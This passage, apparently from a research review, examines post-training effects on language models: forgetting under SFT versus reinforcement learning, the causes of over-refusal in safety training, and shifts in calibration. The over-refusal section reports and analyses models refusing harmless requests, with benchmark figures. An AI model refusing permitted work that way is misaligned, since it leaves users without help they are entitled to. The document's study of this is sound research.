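- **In favour.** In *GFT* (2026), SFT had both the largest divergence and the most forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety and then on school mathematics, and both safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew.
- **Mixed.** *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting rose with divergence on one dataset but often fell with it on another. Each correlation used only six training runs.
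- **Against.** *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear relationship for evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights, but none for GRPO. Since GRPO's scores on the old task stayed stable, there was little forgetting to predict.

Other measures of distance also fail in some cases to predict how much ability a model loses. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation using a different measure of drift. The two models drifted almost equally, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%.

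Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measured KL divergence on the old tasks themselves. Their model trained by reinforcement learning diverged more than their SFT model but kept more of its old abilities. The study used a single 3-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. But it illustrates a basic limit of KL divergence, which rises with harmless changes in wording as well as with lost knowledge.

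### Changing the distance directly

Proximal SFT tests the distance account by keeping the outside responses and limiting how fast the model can move towards them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow the clipping rule from PPO. For each token in the training data, let $r$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under a recent snapshot. Training maximises the average of

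$$\min(r,\; 1+\epsilon)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.28$, once training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 12.8%, that token has no further effect until the next snapshot.

They trained two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical reasoning. The last column averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Instruction following (IFEval) | Six other tests |
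|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 57.5 |
| | SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 | 58.5 |
| | SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 55.4 | 57.7 |
| | Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| | Short SFT, then proximal SFT | 48.2 | 55.1 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 20.1 | 78.1 | 48.5 |
| | SFT | 36.8 | 33.5 | 53.3 |
| | SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 34.2 | 51.8 |
| | Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 69.8 | 57.5 |
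| | Short SFT, then proximal SFT | 38.4 | 33.1 | 56.9 |

Models trained with proximal SFT learned nearly as much mathematics as models trained with ordinary SFT and kept most of their instruction-following ability, so on-policy data isn't necessary to avoid losing that ability. A short period of ordinary SFT before proximal SFT was enough to cause the loss, and proximal SFT did not reverse it.

Some of the apparent loss in instruction following may come from answers that were cut off. Zhu and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens on IFEval, compared with 10,240 on the other tests, and a model trained to reason at length could run out. Clipping most strongly held back words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so the proximal models may simply have reasoned less. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that proximal SFT preserves knowledge. After training on mathematical text, an image-and-text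 version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63.1 to 45.4 on MMLU with SFT, but only to 62.4 with proximal SFT. Mathematics scores were similar under the two methods.

The result fits the distance account, but not perfectly. Clipping limits how far the model moves between snapshots, but the total distance can still grow because the snapshots move too. When Zhu and colleagues kept the snapshot fixed, Qwen kept all of its instruction following but learned little mathematics. The KL penalty, which limits the total distance more directly, hardly helped at the one strength they tried. So it may matter how abruptly a model moves, as well as how far.

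### Why released models show less difference

Models trained with SFT forget much more in these experiments, but Harmon's survey of released models found similar results for SFT and reinforcement learning. The experiments mostly give both methods the same prompts and starting model, and the best of them compare models that learned the new task equally well. Released models differ in all of these respects, and any of these differences could affect the results more than the choice of algorithm does.

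One factor is how well the teacher model matches the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, and the Qwen student beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on a hard science test. But a student can still lose abilities when its teacher is from the same family. Llama 3.1 8B lost up to 38.5 points after learning from a larger Llama.

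The starting model matters too. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* first tested Qwen3-4B for forgetting and found little difference between SFT and on-policy methods. The suspected reason is that Qwen3-4B had already been heavily post-trained for the same benchmarks. A clear gap appeared only with Qwen2.5-7B.

Developers' broader data also gives the model practice at many of its old abilities, much as the share $\lambda$ of old examples does in the theory. Training length also varies, and a long run of reinforcement learning can move a model further than a short run of SFT. Many models trained by reinforcement learning went through SFT first, so a comparison with the base model includes the losses from both stages.

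A developer who finds that a model lost an ability after SFT may therefore not need to switch to reinforcement learning. Lowering the learning rate, adding examples of the old task, or having the model write new responses each epoch would take fewer resources to try, and each would also help show what caused the loss.

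## What makes models refuse harmless requests

Developers don't set out to weaken a model's translation, but they do train it to refuse. Over-refusal is a side effect of that training. There are four common explanations:

- The model trained on too many refusals.
- It saw too few requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer.
- It learned to refuse words and phrases that harmful and harmless requests share.
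- Its training objective rewarded full answers and outright refusals, with nothing in between.

A fall in over-refusal means little without the refusal rate on harmful requests, so each result below needs both numbers.

### Testing for over-refusal

People wrote the prompts in XSTest (2023) by hand, while language models wrote the 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench (2024), which include a hard subset that models often refuse. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed set of models refused on average 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 6% of OR-Bench's. The same models refused 40% of the prompts in the FalseReject dataset, partly because the researchers had kept a prompt only if at least one model refused it. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Llama 3.2 1B fully answered 78% of the FalseReject test prompts, while Llama 3.1 405B fully answered only 56%.

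Researchers still use both older benchmarks, mostly with OR-Bench's hard subset. But three of the studies below trained models on some or all of XSTest's harmless prompts, so those models' good XSTest scores may not carry over to other requests.

A system prompt can make a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers should check it before blaming training. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous or unethical requests. Its refusals of harmless prompts on MOSSBench, an over-refusal test with images, rose from 15% to 28% with no change to its weights.

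### The amount of refusal data

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more harmful prompts and also more harmless prompts that resembled them. The two larger models ended up refusing more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of the harmless look-alikes passed 20%. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms.

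Longer training increases more than the number of refusals, so this doesn't isolate their effect. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) varied that number directly in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuning the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 made attacks much less successful and increased over-refusal only slightly. But the training data also included 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which may have kept over-refusal down.

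Some refusal training seems necessary for a model to start refusing harmless requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 12,000 examples from one of two general datasets. After training on reasoning examples alone, the model responded safely to only 33% of the harmful prompts in Sorry-Bench but gave at least a partial answer to 98% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. After training on Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes refusals, the figures were 95% and 45%. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the refusals may not explain the whole gap.

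### Missing examples of acceptable requests

When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left out the 100 look-alikes, the reasoning model refused up to 54.7% of harmless XSTest prompts, depending on the style of the safety examples. With the look-alikes included, it refused between 6.7% and 12.0%, but the success rate of attacks rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. Before any safety training, that rate was 63.3%.

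Each of those attack rates comes from 150 attempts, so successes rose from 2 or 3 to between 6 and 11. The increase is probably real for at least some of the example styles, but its size is uncertain. The look-alikes also came from XSTest. The test prompts were different but similar in style, so the benefit could be smaller on other harmless requests.

Shayegani and colleagues ran a larger leave-one-out study on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests whether the user asked for a written answer or asked it to point to something in the image. Their full training mix had 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests on similar subjects, and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. The table gives the percentage of requests the model refused.

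| Training data | Harmful, written answer | Harmful, pointing | Harmless, written answer (MOSSBench) | Harmless, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| Full mix | 92.9 | 96.5 | 24.7 | 3.7 |
| Without the 1,400 harmless requests | 99.4 | 99.8 | 91.3 | 68.0 |
| Without any written-answer safety data | 95.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 | 4.3 |

Removing the harmless requests from training raised the refusal rate on harmful questions by 6.5 points but lowered the MOSSBench score by 66.6 points. Training on 120 refusals was enough to cause this, even though the model was also training on 1,548 harmless pointing tasks. Ordinary tasks evidently don't teach a model which suspicious-looking requests it should answer.

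The last row shows that the harmless training examples also have to take the same form as the requests the model should answer. The model in that row still trained on 400 harmless pointing requests and rarely refused similar ones, but it refused more than half of MOSSBench's harmless questions.

Broken outputs can inflate refusal rates. In another run, Shayegani and colleagues removed nearly all the examples that taught the model to give coordinates. The model then mostly stopped pointing at anything, and the judge counted its empty outputs as refusals, so it appeared to refuse every harmless pointing request. Broken outputs don't explain the 91.3%, because the model in that earlier run could still point as well as before.

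A fairer test would replace the 1,400 requests instead of deleting them. Deleting them cut the training data almost in half and raised the share of refusals in it from 4% to 7%. These changes seem unlikely to explain an effect this large, but they could explain part of it.

*FalseReject* tests the same idea by adding data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from base models, so earlier safety training couldn't affect the result, and added 1,300 of their examples to 12,000 general ones. When the general examples came from Tülu 3, the addition raised Llama 3 8B's score on OR-Bench's hard prompts from 45% to 65% and on their own test from 57% to 99%. The share of safe responses to Sorry-Bench's harmful prompts also rose slightly, from 94.7% to 95.6%. The much larger gain on their own test suggests that the model partly learned the dataset's style.

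The metric also makes the result look a little better than it is. A safe partial answer counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. The training examples teach this kind of answer by separating the safe and unsafe readings of a request, answering the safe one and warning about the other. A model that did this for every prompt could score 100% on both measures, even though a user with a harmless question would get an unnecessary warning along with the answer. Reporting full and partial answers separately would show how often that happens.

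### Words that harmful and harmless requests share

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused less than 4% of these prompts. Afterwards it refused 71%, even though the training gave harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to share fewer details with the originals, the model refused 45%.

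They then used 248 cleaned-up prompts as harmless training data instead of about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The results below are percentages for the same Llama model.

| Training method | Harmless data | Refused, OR-Bench hard prompts | Refused, school mathematics | Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| SFT | 22,000 general | 99.9 | 95.8 | 1.4 |
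| SFT | 248 matched | 59.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| RLVR | 22,000 general | 98.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| RLVR | 248 matched | 57.1 | 0.0 | 25.3 |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but under RLVR they also made the model answer three times as many harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method makes models refuse harmless prompts less often than before training, but none of their SFT results show this.

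The advantage over general data is probably exaggerated too. A model just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse 96% of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues used a similar mix of Alpaca and refusals and found that general ability and response quality held up. Something in the setup, perhaps how the two kinds of data were weighted, may have made the general data look worse than it is.

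The comparison changes the number and source of the examples as well as their similarity to the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues came closer to isolating similarity in a smaller experiment, which trained on versions of the matched examples that GPT-4o had rewritten to share fewer details with the harmful prompts. Refusals of everyday chat requests rose from 21% to 55% with mild rewriting and 60% with heavier rewriting. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with mild rewriting and 4.2% with heavier rewriting. Training on examples closer to the harmful prompts therefore makes the model more willing to answer both everyday and harmful requests.

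### Stock apologies

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the training prompts fixed and changed only the responses. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts, with no harmless look-alikes. Most refusals in such data start with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give reasons. Kim and Kim moved or removed each part. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

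| Response to harmful prompts in training | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80 | 4 | 5 |
| Reasons in general terms | 66 | 3 | 2 |

Dropping the stock sentence raised the answer rate by 32 points on harmless prompts and by at most 4 points on harmful ones. On four harder safety tests, the average share of harmful responses was about the same without the sentence (20%) as with it (21%). Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern.

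Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals teach models to rely on superficial cues. This makes sense, because the same sentence fits every harmful prompt and the model only has to learn when to say it, whereas reasons have to fit the request. But moving the stock sentence to the end of the refusal produced 21 of the 32 points of improvement, so much of the harm may come from starting with an apology, which commits the model to refusing before it has written anything about the request.

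Each row seems to come from one small training run, so small differences are weak evidence. Removing the stock sentence also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 6 points but raised Mistral's by 4, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the wording.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tried training on a stock refusal with no reasoning, which harmed different models in different ways. In their 7B model, over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 10.0%, while attacks succeeded just as often as before. In Qwen3-14B, the same data cut successful attacks from 60.0% to 1.3% and raised over-refusal only from 2.7% to 4.0%, but the model's coding score dropped from 63.9 to 25.9.

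### How refusals spread

To explain why training on harmful prompts affects a model's responses to harmless ones, Lu and colleagues estimated how much an update on one prompt would change the model's output on another. The effect between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them was large and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so ordinary SFT did little to separate the two.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, go a step further. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss for answering a look-alike, $g'$ the gradient for refusing it, and $\bar{g}$ the combined gradient from harmful examples. One small step on the harmful examples, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the model's preference for refusing the look-alike by

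$$\Delta\left[\log p(\text{refuse}) - \log p(\text{answer})\right] \approx \eta\,\langle g' - g,\; \bar{g}\rangle$$

If $\bar{g}$ is more similar to $g'$ than to $g$, the step makes refusal more likely. This was the case in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from harmful examples were also very similar to one another, so their effects added up. Gradients from ordinary harmless requests had little in common with them, which may be why training on thousands of ordinary examples does so little to stop the model from refusing harmless requests that look harmful.

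Two-dimensional plots of the model's activations also showed that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes were separate in a middle layer but overlapped more in later ones. The overlap is weaker evidence, because two groups can overlap in two dimensions and still be easy to separate in the full set of activations.

Their remedy, GOAL, has two parts. One removes from each look-alike's gradient the component that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients. The other trains the model to keep look-alike and harmful prompts apart in its activations. All the trained models below were trained on harmful, ordinary and look-alike examples. The first two columns give the percentage of harmless prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered, and the last two give its safety scores on harmful ones.

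| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench hard prompts | JailbreakBench | Four other safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 89.8 | 66.0 | 96 | 97.9 |
| Gradient part only | 92.0 | 72.0 | 95 | 98.1 |
| Activation part only | 90.7 | 69.0 | 96 | 98.5 |
| Both parts | 95.1 | 77.0 | 96 | 98.6 |

Ordinary SFT produced about 40 of the 50 points gained on OR-Bench, so most of the gain came from the examples. On Gemma-7B, however, ordinary SFT lowered the OR-Bench score from 62 to 58, while GOAL raised it to 70.

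The success of the gradient part doesn't confirm the explanation, because the formula attributes the problem to the harmful examples' gradients and GOAL changes only the look-alikes' gradients. Chen, Hao and colleagues avoided weakening the harmful gradients because that could make the model less safe. A more direct test would remove only the part of those gradients that affects look-alikes, then measure refusals of both harmful requests and look-alikes.

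Separating the activations doesn't reliably reduce over-refusal by itself either. Lu and colleagues report that a separate training stage to do this reduces over-refusal while preserving safety. But when Chen, Hao and colleagues retrained models with that method on their own data, two of the three did worse on XSTest than with ordinary SFT.

### Comply or refuse

The fourth explanation concerns what training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI replaced training on when to refuse with training on what a safe answer looks like. In their example, OpenAI's o3, which was trained the earlier way, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

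Safe-completion training scores each response for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1, and rewards

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a full answer to the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview with advice on safety standards scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. The examples in the earlier supervised stage also change, and now show direct answers, limited answers, and refusals that suggest alternatives.

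OpenAI tested this on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data, and differed only in the safety-training method. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5, which used safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour, some of which were harmless.

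| Comparison | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The gap in helpfulness is 23 points between the matched models and 24 between o3 and GPT-5, but the gain in safety is smaller in the matched pair. Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 was 9 points safer than o3 on requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose, and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In the matched pair, safety improved on the ambiguous requests but stayed about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline on those about illicit activity. Some of GPT-5's advantage in safety therefore probably comes from other differences between the models.

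This is strong evidence that safe-completion training makes responses more helpful without making them less safe overall. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because Yuan and colleagues don't report how often either model refused harmless requests. In the matched pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than a point on a four-point scale. For those requests, a refusal with useful alternatives scores higher than a bare one. Gains on harmless requests were small and could reflect fewer refusals or better answers. The share of harmless requests that got the lowest score, which is the score for a bare refusal, would help distinguish the two.

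The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new supervised examples from that of the new reward, since both changed together. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it used to refuse, which could make a model more helpful under either kind of training.

### Which causes the experiments isolate

The best-supported cause is a lack of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the training data. Leaving them out greatly increased over-refusal in a text reasoning model and in a vision-language model, and both studies also measured refusals of harmful requests. The cleanest experiment tested the wording of refusals, but only in small models with few safety examples. The evidence that similarity to harmful prompts causes over-refusal comes from one study, which detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".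 This method could miss the refusals Kim and Kim recommend, which don't apologise.

OpenAI's experiment is the most realistic, but it isolates the safety-training method as a whole, not the method's effect on over-refusal. The amount of refusal data is the least settled of the four factors. A small amount can cause a lot of over-refusal when the training data lacks harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a larger amount seems to cause little when the data includes them, so the two factors probably interact.

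Four training sets would test this. Two would contain few refusals and two would contain many, and one of each pair would also include harmless requests that look harmful. Ordinary examples would make up the difference so that every run is the same length. The order of training would also have to stay fixed, because Son and colleagues found that swapping two stages of refusal training can greatly change over-refusal.

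## What shifts a model's confidence

Developers train models to refuse but seldom train them to match their confidence to their accuracy. OpenAI drew attention to the consequences in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training and that post-training made the match worse. OpenAI released neither version's weights, so outsiders couldn't find out which part of the training was responsible.

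Developers have published little about calibration since then. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who tested released models or trained small ones.

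Pretraining encourages a base model to be calibrated. The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If A is the right answer to 70% of the questions that look alike to the model, the model's average loss on them is lowest when it gives A a probability of 70%. A reward for right answers doesn't encourage calibration in this way, because it is the same whether the model gave the answer a probability of 60% or 99%.

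### Three kinds of confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure. To get the probability of a whole answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each of which depends on the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Long answers have a low total probability even when the model assigns every token a high probability. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.36. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root of the total, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 here.

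Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in nine samples out of ten, its confidence in Canberra is 90%. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users usually see only this third kind, along with hedges such as "I think".

The three kinds of confidence can differ. A model might give 95% as its confidence that the answer is Canberra but answer Sydney in half of its samples. A training stage can also damage one kind and improve another.

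### Three ways to train one model

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three separate ways. They trained one version with SFT on correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, another with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and a third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

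They measured confidence by how strongly the model favours one next token over the others:

$$c = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{v \in \text{top 20}} \log p(v)$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities and $c$ is large. Since $c$ isn't a probability, it can't be compared with accuracy to give an ECE. The experiment therefore tests how well confidence separates success from failure, although Li and colleagues call this calibration.

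Before any reasoning, they checked whether the model's confidence at the first token predicted which problems it would solve. During the reasoning, they stopped attempts early when confidence was low. After the reasoning, they compared a vote among all 256 attempts at each problem with a vote among the most confident 10%. The vote columns show the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four tests.

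| Version | AUROC before reasoning, four tests | AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 only | Vote among all attempts | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 0.613 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| SFT | 0.526 | 0.580 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 0.255 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Reinforcement learning produced the worst confidence before the model reasoned and the best afterwards. An investigator who measured confidence only before or only after reasoning could conclude that the training had worsened it or improved it, depending on which they chose.

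The model's AUROC of 0.320 is well below 0.5, which means it tended to be more confident on the problems it failed. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is bad at judging difficulty, but its confidence still carries information. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than the distilled model's, though a developer would need some labelled problems to discover that the ranking should be reversed.

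The 5.4-point gain from filtering is less precise than it looks, because more than four-fifths of it comes from two AIME tests with only 30 problems each. The direction does hold on the larger MATH500 test, which has 500 problems. There, filtering raised the reinforcement-learning model's score by 3.5 points and lowered the SFT and distilled models' scores by 2.2 and 3.2. A vote among a random 10% of attempts would have been a useful control, since a vote among fewer attempts can score lower regardless of which attempts are included.

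The usefulness of confidence also changed over the course of a solution. In the distilled model, correct solutions started out more confident than wrong ones, but later the wrong ones became more confident. Using only the first 60% of each solution raised the filtered score from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the plain vote. The SFT model's confidence was most useful while the model was still writing. Stopping attempts when confidence dipped saved 70% of the tokens and raised accuracy on the surviving AIME 2024 attempts from 18.8% to 26.9%.

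This is a better comparison than most, but the training method isn't the only difference. Unlike reinforcement learning, SFT and distillation used a teacher, so some of the differences may come from patterns in the teacher's outputs. Each version also seems to come from a single training run. Because the starting model had already been through post-training, the results show what reasoning training adds in mathematics but not what the earlier stages did.

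### Rewarding only right answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, looked more closely at reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward only for right answers. Along with ECE, they measured positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{b:\,\mathrm{conf}_b > \mathrm{acc}_b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b)$$

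They use it because a rise in accuracy alone can lower ECE. If a model is always 98% confident and its accuracy goes from 49% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.49 to 0.38, though its confidence is no more informative than before. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. Accuracy differs between the two kinds of confidence because asking for a stated confidence changes the prompt.

| Measure | Token probabilities: before → after | Stated confidence: before → after |
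|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49.0 → 60.4 | 46.4 → 57.4 |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes overconfidence worse. In these averages, only the PCE for token probabilities supports that, and its published value is inconsistent with the formula. PCE includes only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger, yet after training PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The published PCE figures may be averages over the overconfident answers alone, in which case PCE could rise even if fewer answers were overconfident.

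They also report that average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. That doesn't fit the table either, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and that gap would be about 0.38 after training. The confidence figures may come from other prompts, such as the training problems.

The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm because it doesn't depend on the scale of the confidence scores. After training, both kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, and stated confidence was hardly better than chance. But the falls are modest and appear to come from a single training run.

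The first of Ma and colleagues' two theoretical explanations is that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one right response. But their proof shows only that any mixture of right responses earns just as much. So the reward allows a model to become certain of one response but doesn't require it. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' result that, under ideal conditions, this kind of training keeps right responses in their original proportions.

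The second explanation is that, in an overconfident model, improving accuracy and improving calibration move the weights in opposite directions. But the proof shows how to reduce calibration error only with accuracy held fixed. Suppose right answers have an average confidence of 90% and wrong ones 70%, and training turns a tenth of all attempts from wrong to right. Average confidence rises by 2 points but accuracy rises by 10, so the gap between them narrows. Calibration gets worse only if training also makes the model more confident in each answer, which the proof doesn't cover.

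Their remedy, DCPO, gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a number between 0 and 1. The reasoning tokens get the usual reward for a right answer. The confidence tokens get

$$-\left|\,\text{stated confidence} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{R} + R\right)\right|$$

where $R$ is 1 if this attempt was right and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{R}$ is the share of the eight attempts at the problem that were right. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

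DCPO reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.128, with an accuracy of 60.8%. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%. This ablation is stronger evidence for separating the rewards than the proof is. The rewards are separated only by token, and both still update the same weights.

The result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model's stated confidence less accurate. The ordinary GRPO model was neither rewarded for accurate confidence nor trained to state it. DCPO added both at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

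### Giving the same answer every time

If a model gives the same answer in every sample, agreement is 100% whether the answer is right or wrong, so agreement can't help detect errors. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, March 2026) traces this loss of variety through two series of released checkpoints. One goes from Mistral-7B through SFT and DPO to the chat model Zephyr, and the other goes from Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and clustered them by similar wording.

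| Measure | Zephyr: base → SFT → DPO | Tülu 3: base → SFT → final |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a single cluster | 0% → 1.5% → 4.0% | 0% → 0% → 0.5% |
| Average number of clusters | 9.28 → 8.63 → 8.01 | 9.46 → 9.02 → 9.31 |

Liu names DPO as the main cause, but the Zephyr percentages represent 0, 3 and 8 questions. Even if the eight include all three from the SFT stage, an exact paired test of the increase from 3 to 8 gives $p = 0.06$. Liu's significant results are for the average number of clusters, a measure of variety that SFT reduced slightly more than DPO did (by 0.65 clusters versus 0.62).

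Tülu 3 makes it even harder to blame DPO itself. After its later stages, one question had a single cluster, and the average number of clusters had risen. But the final checkpoint was also trained with RLVR, so DPO might have reduced variety and RLVR restored it. The two recipes also differ in their base models and preference data, and any of these factors could explain the different results.

Token probabilities give a different split for Zephyr. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. DPO accounts for 70% of that decline, so it appears to be the main cause by this measure of confidence, although SFT and DPO appear to contribute equally by another.

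Qwen3-14B lost the most variety. The share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the instruct model. There is no public SFT-only checkpoint, so the loss can't be attributed to a particular stage of post-training. The loss also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, the instruct model's share fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit from 40 tokens to 200.

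Less variety can also be appropriate. A model that knows the capital of Australia should name Canberra every time. To establish that a stage damaged calibration, Liu would also need to show that the repeated answers were wrong more often than their level of agreement implies, but the stage comparisons don't include accuracy.

### The chat format

Researchers usually test a base model on plain text and its post-trained version in a chat template, so a change in calibration could come from the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families both with and without the template. These are the average ECEs on MMLU, calculated over all four options for each question:

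| Kind of confidence | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is right | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

When confidence was measured by the probability of each option, instruction tuning added an average of 13.1 points to the error and the template added another 2.7. The template accounts for about half of the increase in the two Llama models but almost none of it in Qwen3-4B. Base models are also poorly calibrated when they have to state their confidence, so their reputation for good calibration applies mainly to token probabilities.

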